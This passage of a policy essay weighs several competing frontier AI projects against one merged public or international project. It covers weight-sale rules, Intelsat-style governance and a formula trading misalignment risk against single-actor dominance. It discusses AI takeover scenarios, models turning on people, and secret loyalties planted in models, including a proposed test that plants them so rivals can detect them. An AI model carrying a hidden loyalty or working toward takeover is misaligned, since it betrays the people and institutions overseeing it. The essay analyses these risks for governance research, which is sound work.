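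Effective computing power is the amount of calculation used in training, multiplied by how efficiently the training method uses it. Training a model with three times the calculation and a method twice as efficient takes six times the effective computing power.

The weights rule caps the lead in capability, which is the kind of lead that grows during a takeoff. Suppose that the best models' effective computing power normally grows tenfold a year. The table uses this growth rate for the earlier example of a leader whose research speeds up tenfold three months before its rival's.

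| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader's advantage without the rule | Leader's advantage with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 56 times | 10 times |
| 3 | 316 times | 10 times |

Tenfold is one year of ordinary progress in this example, or about 16 points on Epoch's index, compared with 39 points without the rule.

The rule would have to work fast, because at ten times the normal speed the leader needs only about five weeks to make a model tenfold better. The leader would therefore have to hand over each model about five weeks after finishing it. If the paperwork and security checks took another month, the leader would make what would normally be ten months' progress, and its advantage would grow to 68-fold.

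A leader could also skip intermediate models. If it went straight from one model to another with a hundred times the effective computing power, it would have no model at the ten-times mark to sell, so the law would have to require one. And because inspectors can't directly measure the efficiency of a training method, a company could understate it to make its best model look smaller.

Selling weights is also riskier than selling API access, because a seller can monitor API customers and cut them off but can't recall weights it has sold. Thieves could steal the weights from any buyer. If the rivals build on the leader's model, they may inherit its flaws, including any secret loyalty its chief executive planted. On the other hand, a rival with the weights can search the model's internals, which it can't do through an API. The rule therefore makes projects easier to inspect, but less independent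 unless buyers use the weights mainly for inspection.

Companies release open-weight models voluntarily, but no government has forced a frontier project to sell its weights. A loose precedent is the 1956 settlement in which the United States made the telephone monopoly AT&T license its existing patents to other American companies, mostly free of charge. AT&T's rivals still had to build the products themselves, whereas a buyer of weights would get a working model.

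Hadshar and Davidson think that measures like these, together with outside oversight, could make the risk of a decisive strategic advantage very low if governments implemented them well. They add that the leading project would still be hugely powerful.

### Computing power and money for weaker projects

Governments could pay for a weaker project's chips, reserve part of the national supply for it or require cloud companies to serve it on equal terms. Sellers already allocate chips among customers. The Justice Department has explored whether Nvidia offered larger allocations to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to NDTV.

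The effect of giving a smaller project more computing power depends on whether it comes from new chips or from the leader's share. Three projects with 50, 30 and 20 units of computing power have an effective number of projects of 2.6. Giving the smallest 10 new units raises that to 2.8, while moving 10 units from the largest to the smallest raises it to 2.9. Moving units also leaves the industry's total unchanged.

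If AI research compounds, helping a follower early is far cheaper than helping it late. In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^f, a follower stops losing ground when the ratio of its k to the leader's reaches the ratio of the leader's capability to its own, raised to the power f − 1. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power spent on research only doubles its pace. With f at 1.5, the follower's computing power would then have to exceed the leader's by the same factor as the leader's capability exceeds its own. In the earlier example, the follower would need 1.27 times the leader's computing power at the start, 2.25 times after 18 months and 4 times after 21 months, when no plausible subsidy would be enough.

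Konwinski thinks the smaller budget of his proposed research commons might push researchers towards methods that rich companies overlook. That is possible, but a commons two years behind the leading project can't keep it in check. Public programmes such as the US National AI Research Resource pilot have given academics computing time, but far less than frontier training needs.

This measure is easier to verify than most of the others, because chips and data centres are physical and use a lot of electricity. A recipient might still resell its allocation or turn out to be a front for a larger company. As with limits on pace, a fixed formula in law would give officials less power over developers than case-by-case awards would.

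### A cautious public project

A government could also build its own frontier project. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a cautious public project can encourage private companies to be more careful. The government would also gain experts who understand frontier systems and don't work for the companies they inspect.

A publicly funded frontier project would cost at least as much as a private competitor, and it would compete with the others for researchers and chips. Nobody has tried this at the frontier. Public institutions in Switzerland released an open model called Apertus in 2025, but it was well behind the best commercial systems.

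The main danger of a public project is that it might not stay cautious. After a foreign breakthrough, a minister could order it to win, and it would join the race with government funding. A president could also use it for the kind of takeover that having several projects is meant to prevent. Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and a public project could answer to both. It could also publish its safety spending and its conditions for training a stronger model, so that outsiders would notice if either changed.

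A public project need not match the leader in everything. If it could buy weights under the ten-times rule, it could spend its money on testing and monitoring, and it would never lag the leader by more than a year of ordinary progress.

### Sharing research findings

Developers could publish what they learn about making models more capable, by agreement or because a law requires it. In Gan's model, full and immediate publication removes the reasons to race, but this depends heavily on publication being immediate. With his figure for how much a head start counts, keeping a finding private for just three months raises a project's odds against each rival by about 25 percent.

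Sharing research used to be normal among AI companies. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and competitors built on it. Companies have since become more secretive because their findings are worth more. If they had a duty to publish, they could still release papers that omit the settings that matter, or leave their engineers' know-how unwritten. To catch this, an evaluator inside each company would have to compare the internal research with the published version, and even a good evaluator would miss some omissions.

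Published findings reach foreign governments and criminals too. Gan points out that sharing findings only among domestic companies would require limiting foreign access, which is hard when thousands of employees know the material. Sharing only safety findings avoids most of these problems, but it doesn't help a trailing project catch up. An agreement among competitors to share findings may also raise competition-law questions. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a top US official said enforcers need to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem.

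### What the measures do to the race

Most of these measures change how hard projects race, and several put dangerous abilities into more hands.

| Measure | Effect on racing | Spread of dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Raises it by keeping more rivals | None directly |
| Several suppliers | Raises it slightly by funding weaker rivals | More companies learn military uses |
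| Duty to sell internal models | Removes the reward for a hidden lead, but may shorten testing | High unless someone vets buyers |
| Cheap access and sale of weights | Limits what a leader gains by hurrying | High, and permanent for weights |
| Computing power for weaker projects | Raises it, less so if chips move from the leader | One more project able to build dangerous systems |
| Cautious public project | Lowers it only if the project stays cautious | One more target for thieves |
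| Shared findings | Lowers it if sharing is complete and quick | High, including to foreign states |

Gan's numbers show how a smaller gap can mean harder racing. Suppose one of three projects is a year ahead of two equal rivals. In his contest, it has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, and each rival has about 22 percent. The prize is worth three times what each project keeps if it loses, so arriving a month earlier raises a project's expected wealth by a fraction

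0.075 × 3q(1 − q) / (3q + 1)

where q is its chance of winning. That comes to 2.1 percent for the leader and 2.3 percent for each follower.

If a rule gives the followers enough computing power to catch up, each project's chance of winning becomes 33 percent, and a month's head start is worth 2.5 percent to each. The benefit is that the leader's chance of winning falls by two fifths. But the leader's incentive to hurry rises by about a fifth, and its rivals' incentive also rises slightly.

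This applies to a rule that closes the gap once and then leaves the projects to compete, but not to a permanent cap. If the leader has to sell weights whenever it gets ten times ahead, then once it reaches that limit, moving faster also moves its rivals forward and doesn't increase its share of the prize. Its only gain from speed is then earlier income, which Gan puts at 0.25 percent a month. The followers still have a strong reason to catch up, unless they decide to save their money and wait for the leader's next model. In that case the cap would keep several projects in the field, but only one would be doing the research.

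### Signs that pluralism is failing

A growing gap in capability between the leader and the runner-up is a better sign that one project is becoming dominant than a falling number of companies, which would probably come last. A regulator would have to measure the gap in points as well as months. If the runner-up stays three months behind while the leader's progress speeds up from 1.3 points a month to 3, the gap grows from about 4 points to 9.

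Public indexes are too imprecise to show a change that small. A more direct test would measure whether rivals can still act as checks on the leader. An independent laboratory could plant secret loyalties in copies of the leader's newest model and ask the other projects' systems to find them. If they found four out of five in January and one out of five in December, the other projects would no longer be an effective check, whatever the rankings showed. The leader would have to provide the model, and the test would have to be run somewhere secure.

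Models that stay inside a company are another sign. Each project could report, in confidence, when it first used a model internally and when outsiders could first buy access. A longer delay may only mean that the company is testing the model, so the regulator should ask whether the company is also using it. A company gains an advantage if it uses a model for its own research for four months without selling it, but not if the model sits unused. The share of computing power that goes to customers matters for the same reason. If it falls from 45 percent to 15 while the company keeps buying chips, the company has found a more valuable use for them than selling access.

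Frontier projects may come to depend on fewer chipmakers and clouds, and the state may come to depend on fewer frontier projects. Both risks need watching. To monitor the first, a regulator could track the effective number of projects, grouped by cloud owner, and which projects get chips first in a shortage. To monitor the second, it could track the largest share of military or government systems that run on any one project's models, and how long it takes in drills to switch to another's.

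The regulator also needs to be able to act in time. The CMA's inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI took 15 months and ended with a finding that it had no jurisdiction, while the full-speed takeoff in Gan's baseline lasts 18 months. Forethought says its safeguards must be in place by the time AI systems can meaningfully help with a coup. A law could set the response in advance, for example by requiring the leader to start selling weights once the measured gap has exceeded a stated size for two months running. The leader would no doubt dispute the measurement, so the law should also keep the duty in force while a court decides.

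## The case for a single joint project

Keeping rival AI projects in business takes a lot of intervention, including merger reviews, purchasing rules and compulsory sales of model weights. Some people would rather merge the rivals into one project under public control, because they see racing as the greater danger and think this could stop it.

### What one project could do

In Gan's model, a single project chooses the same slow pace as rivals under a common rule, and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent, compared with 75 percent for rivals without the rule. The head of a single project could order that pace, while separate companies would have to agree on it, check one another's unreleased models and stay within competition law.

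According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), today's developers want to slow down, or claim to, but can't because others would overtake them. The paper considers a joint global project that could spend more on safety while restrictions on everyone else stayed in force. It concedes that this would take perhaps unprecedented cooperation between states and that the project might become powerful compared with any one of its members.

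Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time during a takeoff could be hugely valuable. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he explains that AI systems could by then be doing far more safety research than people can do now. A company with a rival three months behind could hardly pause for that long.

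Merging also pools computing power. Three companies that each spend $100 billion on similar models could together spend $100 billion on one such model, or $300 billion on a much stronger one. If quadrupling computing power doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumes, tripling it makes research about 1.7 times as fast. The merged project could build a larger lead over foreign rivals and use it to pause. It would also have only one perimeter to defend against theft, though thieves would have more reason to target it.

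Some supporters of public ownership care less about racing than about who owns the companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving such a dangerous technology to oligarchs. Having several companies check one another doesn't answer this objection, because billionaires would still control the technology. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument. If the takeoff is large enough, the first project to build AGI decides whom the AI obeys and might become a de facto world government. Nobody designed company boards to oversee that much power, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore one. Democracies at least have experience of limiting rulers. Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that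 every major technological revolution brings calls for central control and that governments should resist such calls over AI.

### A national programme

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a national "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI the top recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

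Despite the programme's name, the commission did not recommend merging companies. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for suppliers. Five competing companies could each hold such a contract. The programme would also be "dedicated to racing", so it would lack the restraint that makes a single project attractive to people worried about safety.

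*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a real merger under direct government control without endorsing one. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to be able to abandon its goal if the evidence shows it can't build AGI safely. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could block the training of new models. Engineers as well as managers could trigger an emergency pause, staff could dissent through a protected channel, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The project would also need a plan for dealing with a power grab from within.

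The Manhattan Project is a poor comparison because, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out, the US government initiated and oversaw the whole atomic project, whereas private companies built today's AI. A government that wanted one project would have to take over businesses that already have owners, customers and debts.

In October 2026, President Trump put his intelligence director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica* compares the move to the Manhattan Project because it concentrates decisions in the executive and leaves Congress out, at least for now. But the AI companies remain separate, and they can pool some resources without merging. Several have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing power to the government's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier.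 Point It at Cancer* (2026).

### An allied partnership

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he compares it to the F-35 fighter program, which an American company leads and allies help fund and build. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending. He expects a frontier computing cluster to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Allies could share that cost and supply things America lacks, such as Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese chips.

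Belfield judges projects by seven properties and ranks three kinds of project on each, with 1 as the best.

| Property | Meaning | One company | One country | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process, and it shares the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Outsiders can't steal the system and misuse it | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Nobody deploys the AI before rigorous tests show that it is aligned | 3 | 2 | 1 |
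| Non-adversarial | No harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | Little risk of provoking a conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | The project is unlikely to use AI to control people or erode democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could really happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks are Belfield's own judgements, which he offers as a contribution to the debate. As an assessment of pluralism, they are weakest in the column for companies, because he discusses rivalry between companies as a cause of haste and a source of new ideas, but not as a limit on what any one company can do. A reader who took that limit into account might rank several companies first on misuse.

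The allies' good score on misuse also depends on how much say they would have. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after consulting the allies, because voting could cause gridlock. The allies' main protection would be the option to leave and take their money and chips with them.

The partnership would grow in stages, beginning with a pilot that buys the next generation of chips and trains one frontier model. If that went well, the partnership would scale up and then absorb the remaining frontier projects. Belfield wouldn't ban private frontier training, but chipmakers would sell the newest chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively, for a fixed period. Private developers could join, build on its models or train smaller ones. He acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", but notes that rising costs are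 concentrating it anyway.

### An international project with shared ownership

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. He and Rose Hadshar describe its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1964, the United States had the best technology but chose to share ownership with Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, partly to win friends during the Cold War. It held 60.1 percent of the votes, but important decisions also needed some allied votes. Private companies competed to build the satellites.

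The founding members of "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, for much larger training runs than would otherwise happen. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access to the AI and a share of the profits. China could join, though not as a founder, whereas Belfield would keep China out because of the risk of espionage.

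The United States would own 52 percent, the other founders would together own 15 percent, and 10 percent would go to countries that followed the rules. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and which values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

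The two-thirds rule restrains the United States less than it seems to. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all eight other founders together would have 67 percent, just enough to pass. But companies could buy shares without getting votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percent of shares that carried votes. That is 67.5 percent of the vote, so it could pass the two-thirds test by itself unless the treaty fixed its vote at 52 percent. It would still need five other founders to agree.

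The proposal has safeguards besides votes. Half of the data centres would be outside America, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for all the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide the key material so that at least six founders would have to cooperate to use the weights. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept foreign kill switches. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* gives a milder alternative, in which each founder can destroy only its own chips. That check would be much weaker, because if every ally destroyed its chips, America would still have half the computing power, and on Gan's assumption its research would slow by only about 29 percent.

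The original Intelsat had another safeguard, a deadline for renegotiation. New terms took effect in 1973 and capped America's share of the vote at 40 percent. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for over a decade, then lost ground to national and regional satellites and undersea cables, and became a private company in 2001. MacAskill wants his AGI treaty to be temporary too. But Intelsat's customers could eventually launch their own satellites, whereas this project would ban rival training runs. It might also have superintelligent AI by the time the talks began, so America would have less reason to give up votes.

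MacAskill tentatively called an international project the best feasible option, but has since become more hesitant. He now thinks it more likely that a takeoff driven by better software would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve misalignment, both of which weaken the case for a monopoly.

### Hadshar and Davidson's comparison

In Forethought's 2024 note, Hadshar and Davidson compared how one Western project and several would affect racing at home, racing with China, security, and concentration of power.

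A single project would probably reduce domestic racing, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside it could still race one another, and regulation could slow separate companies without merging them. A merger would also remove the competitive pressure on companies to look responsible, for instance by publishing safety research.

They expect the clearest harm to come from concentration of power. A single project would control more resources than any one of several would, and no outside experts would have comparable systems. It would also have less reason to sell its best AI and would work more closely with the government. How much worse this is depends on two unknowns: how far power would concentrate anyway, and whether anyone can design a single project that sells widely and stays within its limits.

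It is unclear whether a merged project's better security would outweigh the stronger attacks it would attract. The effect of a merger on the race with China is also uncertain.

#### The effect on the race with China

The argument for merging is that it could give America a larger lead, and so less reason to rush. Speeding up now could let it slow down later, when the danger is greatest. Hadshar and Davidson list several ways this could fail. China might merge its own projects, and do so faster. A merged American project might be more bureaucratic and have fewer new ideas. China might also try to delay the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

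An example shows how much depends on China's response. Suppose China starts seven months behind, the average gap Epoch AI has measured. Each country has three equal projects, and merging makes research 1.7 times as fast, as above. The table shows the position a year later.

| What happens | American lead, in months of ordinary progress | How long America could pause before China caught up |
|---|---|---|
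| Nobody merges | 7 | 7 months |
| Only America merges | 15.8 | 15.8 months |
| America merges but loses a quarter of its speed to bureaucracy | 10.6 | 10.6 months |
| Both merge | 7 | 4 months |
| Both merge, and only America loses a quarter of its speed | 1.8 | 1 month |

If America and China each merge their AI projects, the gap in capability stays the same, but China can close it sooner because it moves faster. America has less time to pause than if neither had merged. The benefit of a merger therefore depends on China not copying it, or having too few chips to gain much from copying it.

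Even a long lead helps only if the project uses it to slow down. Hadshar and Davidson say that slowing down may be politically hard for a project whose purpose is to beat China. Rendall and colleagues add that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on essential safety research. Merging domestic projects would leave both countries in what they call "global Russian roulette". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing would increase nuclear instability, and think international cooperation could deliver most of the benefits countries hope to gain by winning.

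Belfield argues that an allied project would make a rival government less afraid of a surprise attack, because the project's leaders would first have to persuade several allies and companies to take part. They would also have to tell members when a training run will start and how much computing power it will use, and they could pass some of that information to China. This is an advantage over a secret national project. But his plan also keeps the newest chips from China, and China's leaders might find that so threatening that no shared information would reassure them.

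#### The verdict and how it could be wrong

Hadshar and Davidson's tentative verdict, that merging would probably do more harm than good, rests on a comparison of risks. They think it would greatly concentrate power without much reducing the risk of an AI takeover, because China would speed up and because governments could restrain racing at home in other ways. They add that anyone very confident that merging would be good shouldn't be, and they list seven ways their own guess could be wrong:

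1. Governments might be able to secure one project well enough, but not several.
2. Without a merger, regulation might fail to reduce racing between Western companies.
3. China might not speed up as much as America, perhaps because it lacks chips.
4. Someone might find a robust way for a single project to sell advanced AI widely and guard against a coup.
5. The danger from misaligned AI or the spread of terrible weapons might outweigh the danger from concentrated power.
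6. A really good version of a merged project might become achievable, or the achievable versions of several projects might be bad.
7. A merger might be closer to inevitable than they think.

Two years later, the second possibility looks more serious. The leading developers have asked for limits on pace, but the only agreement they have signed with the White House is voluntary and doesn't cover pace. The fifth probably matters most. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10 percent. Someone who accepts Gan's 75 percent for three racing projects would have to fear dictatorship very much to reach Hadshar and Davidson's verdict.

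They also think a good version of either arrangement is better than a bad version of the other. Both arrangements need a competent US government, either to run one project or to regulate several, and a government that can't be trusted to regulate four companies well is unlikely to run a merged one well.

### Whether the checks would last

A single project could have an independent board, published audits and a duty to sell access to its models. Hadshar and Davidson reply that such checks are "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so a leader could withdraw them more easily. For example, if the law required the project to sell every model within a month of finishing it, the president could suspend the rule for 90 days in a crisis, then renew the suspension. The project would lose no customers, because they would have nowhere else to go. Hadshar and Davidson haven't seen a convincing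 plan for making a merged project respect its limits once it had huge power.

Supporters of a merger can answer that the existence of rivals also depends on policy, since a government can allow companies to merge or force them to. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Defense Production Act might let a president steer so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model, even though the companies would keep their names and shareholders. She notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. Belfield reads the act more narrowly, as a power to put government orders first. But Hegseth's threat to use it against Anthropic shows that using it against an AI company isn't just a theoretical possibility. Forethought even treats the state's power to seize a company as a safeguard, because it makes a company less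 likely than a government to end up ruling the world.

Rivals are therefore not permanent either, but they are harder to remove than a rule, because a government has to act openly against people who can resist. One confidential order could cancel an audit inside a merged project, whereas absorbing four companies would mean redirecting chips, fighting shareholders in court and persuading thousands of researchers not to quit. The two main court rulings on Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department came about six and seven months after the ban. A delay that long would take up about a third of an 18-month takeoff, which might give Congress or the public enough time to react.

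This protection is weaker with fewer companies, and weaker still in a war, when Congress itself might approve the merger. It also doesn't help if the government leaves the companies separate and gives them all the same order.

MacAskill's kill switches and divided weights are a partial exception to the argument against a single project. A president who can repeal a rule still can't order a foreign government to hand over its part of a key. This check lasts only as long as the other governments really hold their parts, and it fails if someone secretly copies the decrypted weights while the project is using them.

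### One project to train, many firms to sell

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a compromise in which a central project would do only pretraining and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them.

Belfield describes a similar arrangement for his partnership. Licensed companies or public agencies in each member country would receive the weights, adapt them for particular uses and sell access. He compares the central project to a plant that enriches uranium and ships fuel to power stations under inspection. Inspectors would make sure that licence holders didn't copy the model or train dangerous abilities into it.

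The arrangement keeps competition among sellers but leaves a monopoly behind them.

| Check | What survives | What goes |
|---|---|---|
| Selling | Companies compete on price and service | The project can hold back its best model |
| Exposure | Companies with the weights can search the model for faults | No outsider has trained a comparable model or seen how the project trained this one |
| Defence | Companies can build different monitoring tools | Every monitor starts from the same model |
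| Switching | Customers can leave a bad seller | Nobody can leave the project |
| Separation | Companies can refuse an order and sue | The project and the government may answer to the same person |

If five equal companies sell AI built on one project's model, there are effectively five sellers but only one source. An army that buys drones from one company and a monitor from another may get both with the same secret loyalty. Either company could search for the loyalty, but whoever planted it would have tried to make it survive the companies' changes to the model. The compromise therefore protects customers from high prices and poor service much better than it protects a country from a coup. Outside auditors with access to the project's training data and code would help, though their access would again depend on a rule that someone could withdraw.

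The compromise might not end racing either, because much of the progress can come from training after pretraining, as OpenAI's perplexity figures suggested. Companies that received a shared model could still race to turn it into more capable and more dangerous agents through reinforcement learning. Belfield's comparison with uranium fails for the same reason. Power-station fuel needs much more enrichment before it can go into a bomb, and enrichment plants are hard to hide, but a company with a frontier model's weights already has a large part of what it needs to build a dangerous agent.

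The central project could also do the later training. The companies would then do little except build products, and few people outside the project would know how to make a frontier model. The companies could still sell good medical or legal software, but they would be poorly placed to start a rival if the project went wrong.

Hadshar and Davidson also suggest the reverse arrangement, in which several projects train their own models but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable one. This keeps independent models that can check one another, and the central body can hold every project to a common pace. But the projects still pay to duplicate one another's work, and the body could favour one project by approving its next model first.

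## When several projects help and when they backfire

People can reason correctly and still disagree about whether Forethought's case for several projects outweighs the danger in Gan's race results. A simple formula helps find which estimates the disagreement depends on.

### A formula for the trade-off

Let m be the chance of a misalignment catastrophe, and let d be the chance of single-actor dominance if no such catastrophe happens. Let w be how bad dominance is compared with a catastrophe, so that 0 means harmless and 1 means equally bad. The expected loss is then

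L = m + (1 − m) × d × w

The factor 1 − m is there because nobody can dominate a world that misaligned AI has already taken over. Every number in the table is an assumption.

| Arrangement | m | d | w | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 5% | 15% | 0.5 | 12.1% |
| Three projects that stay close | 8% | 6% | 0.5 | 10.8% |
| Three projects, one far ahead after a fast takeoff | 8% | 13% | 0.5 | 14.0% |

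For one project, the sum is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.121. Three projects race, which raises m to 8 percent, but they also restrain one another, which lowers d to 6 percent. On these numbers, pluralism helps. In the bottom row, a fast takeoff puts one project so far ahead that the others can hardly restrain it. The public then bears the risks of a race with little protection, so one project would be better.

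If nothing else changes, the two arrangements break even when three projects have a d of about 9 percent. Roughly, several projects are worth having if the points they add to m are fewer than w times the points they take off d. Here they add 3 points to m and w is 0.5, so they have to take more than 6 points off d.

### How people reach opposite conclusions

The next table keeps d at 15 percent for one project and 6 percent for three, and changes the other assumptions.

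| Assumptions | Loss with one project | Loss with three |
|---|---|---|
| m of 5% and 8%, w = 0.2 | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| m of 5% and 8%, w = 0.5 | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| m of 5% and 8%, w = 1 | 19.3% | 13.5% |
| m of 15% and 24%, w = 0.5 | 21.4% | 26.3% |
| m of 15% and 24%, w = 1 | 27.8% | 28.6% |

With the lower values of m, one project is better when w is below about 0.34, and three are better when it is above that. Someone who thinks dominance is a fifth as bad as a catastrophe should therefore prefer one project, while someone who thinks it is half as bad should prefer three, even if they agree about everything else. If misalignment is three times as likely, one project is slightly better even for someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad.

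Nobody can measure w, but there are arguments about it. 80,000 Hours points out that small groups with unchecked power committed many of history's worst atrocities, such as the Khmer Rouge's murder of a quarter of all Cambodians. Even a kind ruler would impose a narrow set of values on the future. On the other hand, AI might make everyone rich, and a ruler certain to stay in power would have less reason to torture dissidents. 80,000 Hours doesn't find these reassurances especially convincing.

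The value of w depends largely on how long dominance would last. Suppose a permanent dictatorship is as bad as a catastrophe and one that falls after 20 years is a tenth as bad. If the two are equally likely, w is 0.55. Someone who thinks a permanent, cruel tyranny would be worse than extinction could put w above 1.

Estimates of m differ just as much. Hadshar and Davidson put it below 10 percent, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on us.

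The formula leaves out war and deliberate misuse of AI. 80,000 Hours notes that terrorists would find it harder to get help with a bioweapon if only one developer had the dangerous capability. In the baseline, three projects remain slightly better than one if having three adds 1 percentage point of that risk to m, but one is better if it adds 2 points.

### What published scenarios assume

The AI Futures Project has published two detailed scenarios. *AI 2027* (2025) ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In *AI 2040* (July 2026), a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human expert, then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

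The group favours many projects. Kokotajlo said a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible, and that other companies and countries should be able to catch up. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would spread power across more companies and countries. When critics worried that governments might make the deal authoritarian, one of the plan's authors replied in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* that the deal would at least put frontier AI in more hands and let the public see more.

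Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan that would let followers catch up with the leading AI companies. Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models in monitored data centres. The United States and China would set the same ceiling on capabilities and raise it at the same time. Companies would publish their research methods, so a follower could learn how the leader had reached the ceiling and reach it too.

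Kokotajlo's group puts the chance of a plan like this happening at 5 to 20 percent, and he thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 percent even if it did. In its worked example, the group gives a full-speed takeoff a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If w is 0.5, meaning single-actor dominance is half as bad as total catastrophe, then even a plan that made such dominance certain would have an expected loss of 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5, or 57.5 percent, which is lower than 75. For anyone with these estimates, whether a rule binds the projects matters far more than how many there are.

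*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much time they leave for safety work. Plan A has strong international cooperation and about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months for safety work, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support. Plan C fits poorly with several closely matched projects, because a company whose rivals are three weeks behind doesn't have the lead it requires.

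*AI centralization and the One Ring* describes the dangers of a single project that reaches AGI first. It is deliberately one-sided and acknowledges that one project might be the best available option, because separate developers may find it harder to keep safety standards high.

#### How long a takeoff leaves

Gan measures progress through the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff on an index from 0, when AI automates the engineering work of AI research, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress speeds up so much that the halfway point comes after about 15 months. If a rival follows the same path a few months later, Gan's equations give its position on the day the leader finishes:

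| How far behind the rival is | Rival's position on the index | How much faster the leader's AI does research on the same chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.75 | 1.8 times |
| 3 months | 0.49 | 3.2 times |
| 6 months | 0.29 | 5.1 times |

*Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, quotes *AI 2040* as putting only two months between AI at the level of top experts and superintelligence. If both figures are right, a rival three months behind would still lack top-expert AI when the leader reached superintelligence. Companies a few months apart are normally in a close race, but in a takeoff this fast they would have to be within a few weeks of each other.

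### When progress stays gradual

All the checks work if leads are small and no takeoff happens. Rivals can inspect one another's models, customers can switch, and a court or legislature has years to respond to a scandal. The race is also milder, because a company that arrives a month late loses only some sales. If we assume that m is 3 percent and d is 2 percent with three projects, the loss is 4.0 percent, compared with 6.9 percent for one project with an assumed m of 2 percent and d of 10 percent.

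If AI capabilities plateau, the main threat to having several independent projects is a lack of money. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a scenario in which businesses adopt AI slowly because they must customise it, review its security and train staff. Private investors lose patience and stop funding huge new training facilities. AI companies without a rich parent company might then merge or close. A related paper from the Centre, by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), treats a plateau in capabilities and a consolidation of corporate power as two separate futures, but a long plateau could lead to consolidation. Merger control and buying from several suppliers are slow remedies, but a plateau would give them time to work.

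### When takeoff is fast

If several projects go through a fast takeoff only weeks apart, they can still examine and defend against one another's systems, but other checks weaken. Each project has a strong reason to keep its best model for its own research, and replacing a supplier took the US military up to six months in 2026, which is a third of the takeoff. Racing is also most intense, because every project thinks the order of arrival may settle everything, and none can pause for long. With an m of 12 percent and a d of 10, the loss is 16.4 percent with three projects and 17.8 percent with one. This advantage is small, and one project would be better if racing raised m above about 13.4 percent.

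Several projects become worse than one if one of them is months ahead. Rivals can no longer tell what the leader's system is doing, and customers who switch get something far worse. The other companies can still sue, lobby and talk to journalists. The leader could use its lead for safety, as in Greenblatt's Plan C, but nobody can make it do so, and its rivals may take more risks to catch up. If m is 10 percent and d is 22 percent, the loss is 19.9 percent with three projects and 17.8 percent with one.

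A merger may not be the best response, though. Requiring the leader to sell its rivals slightly older models would reduce the loss to 15.4 percent if it lowered d from 22 to 12 percent. The requirement would have to be in force before the takeoff began.

### When misalignment is likely

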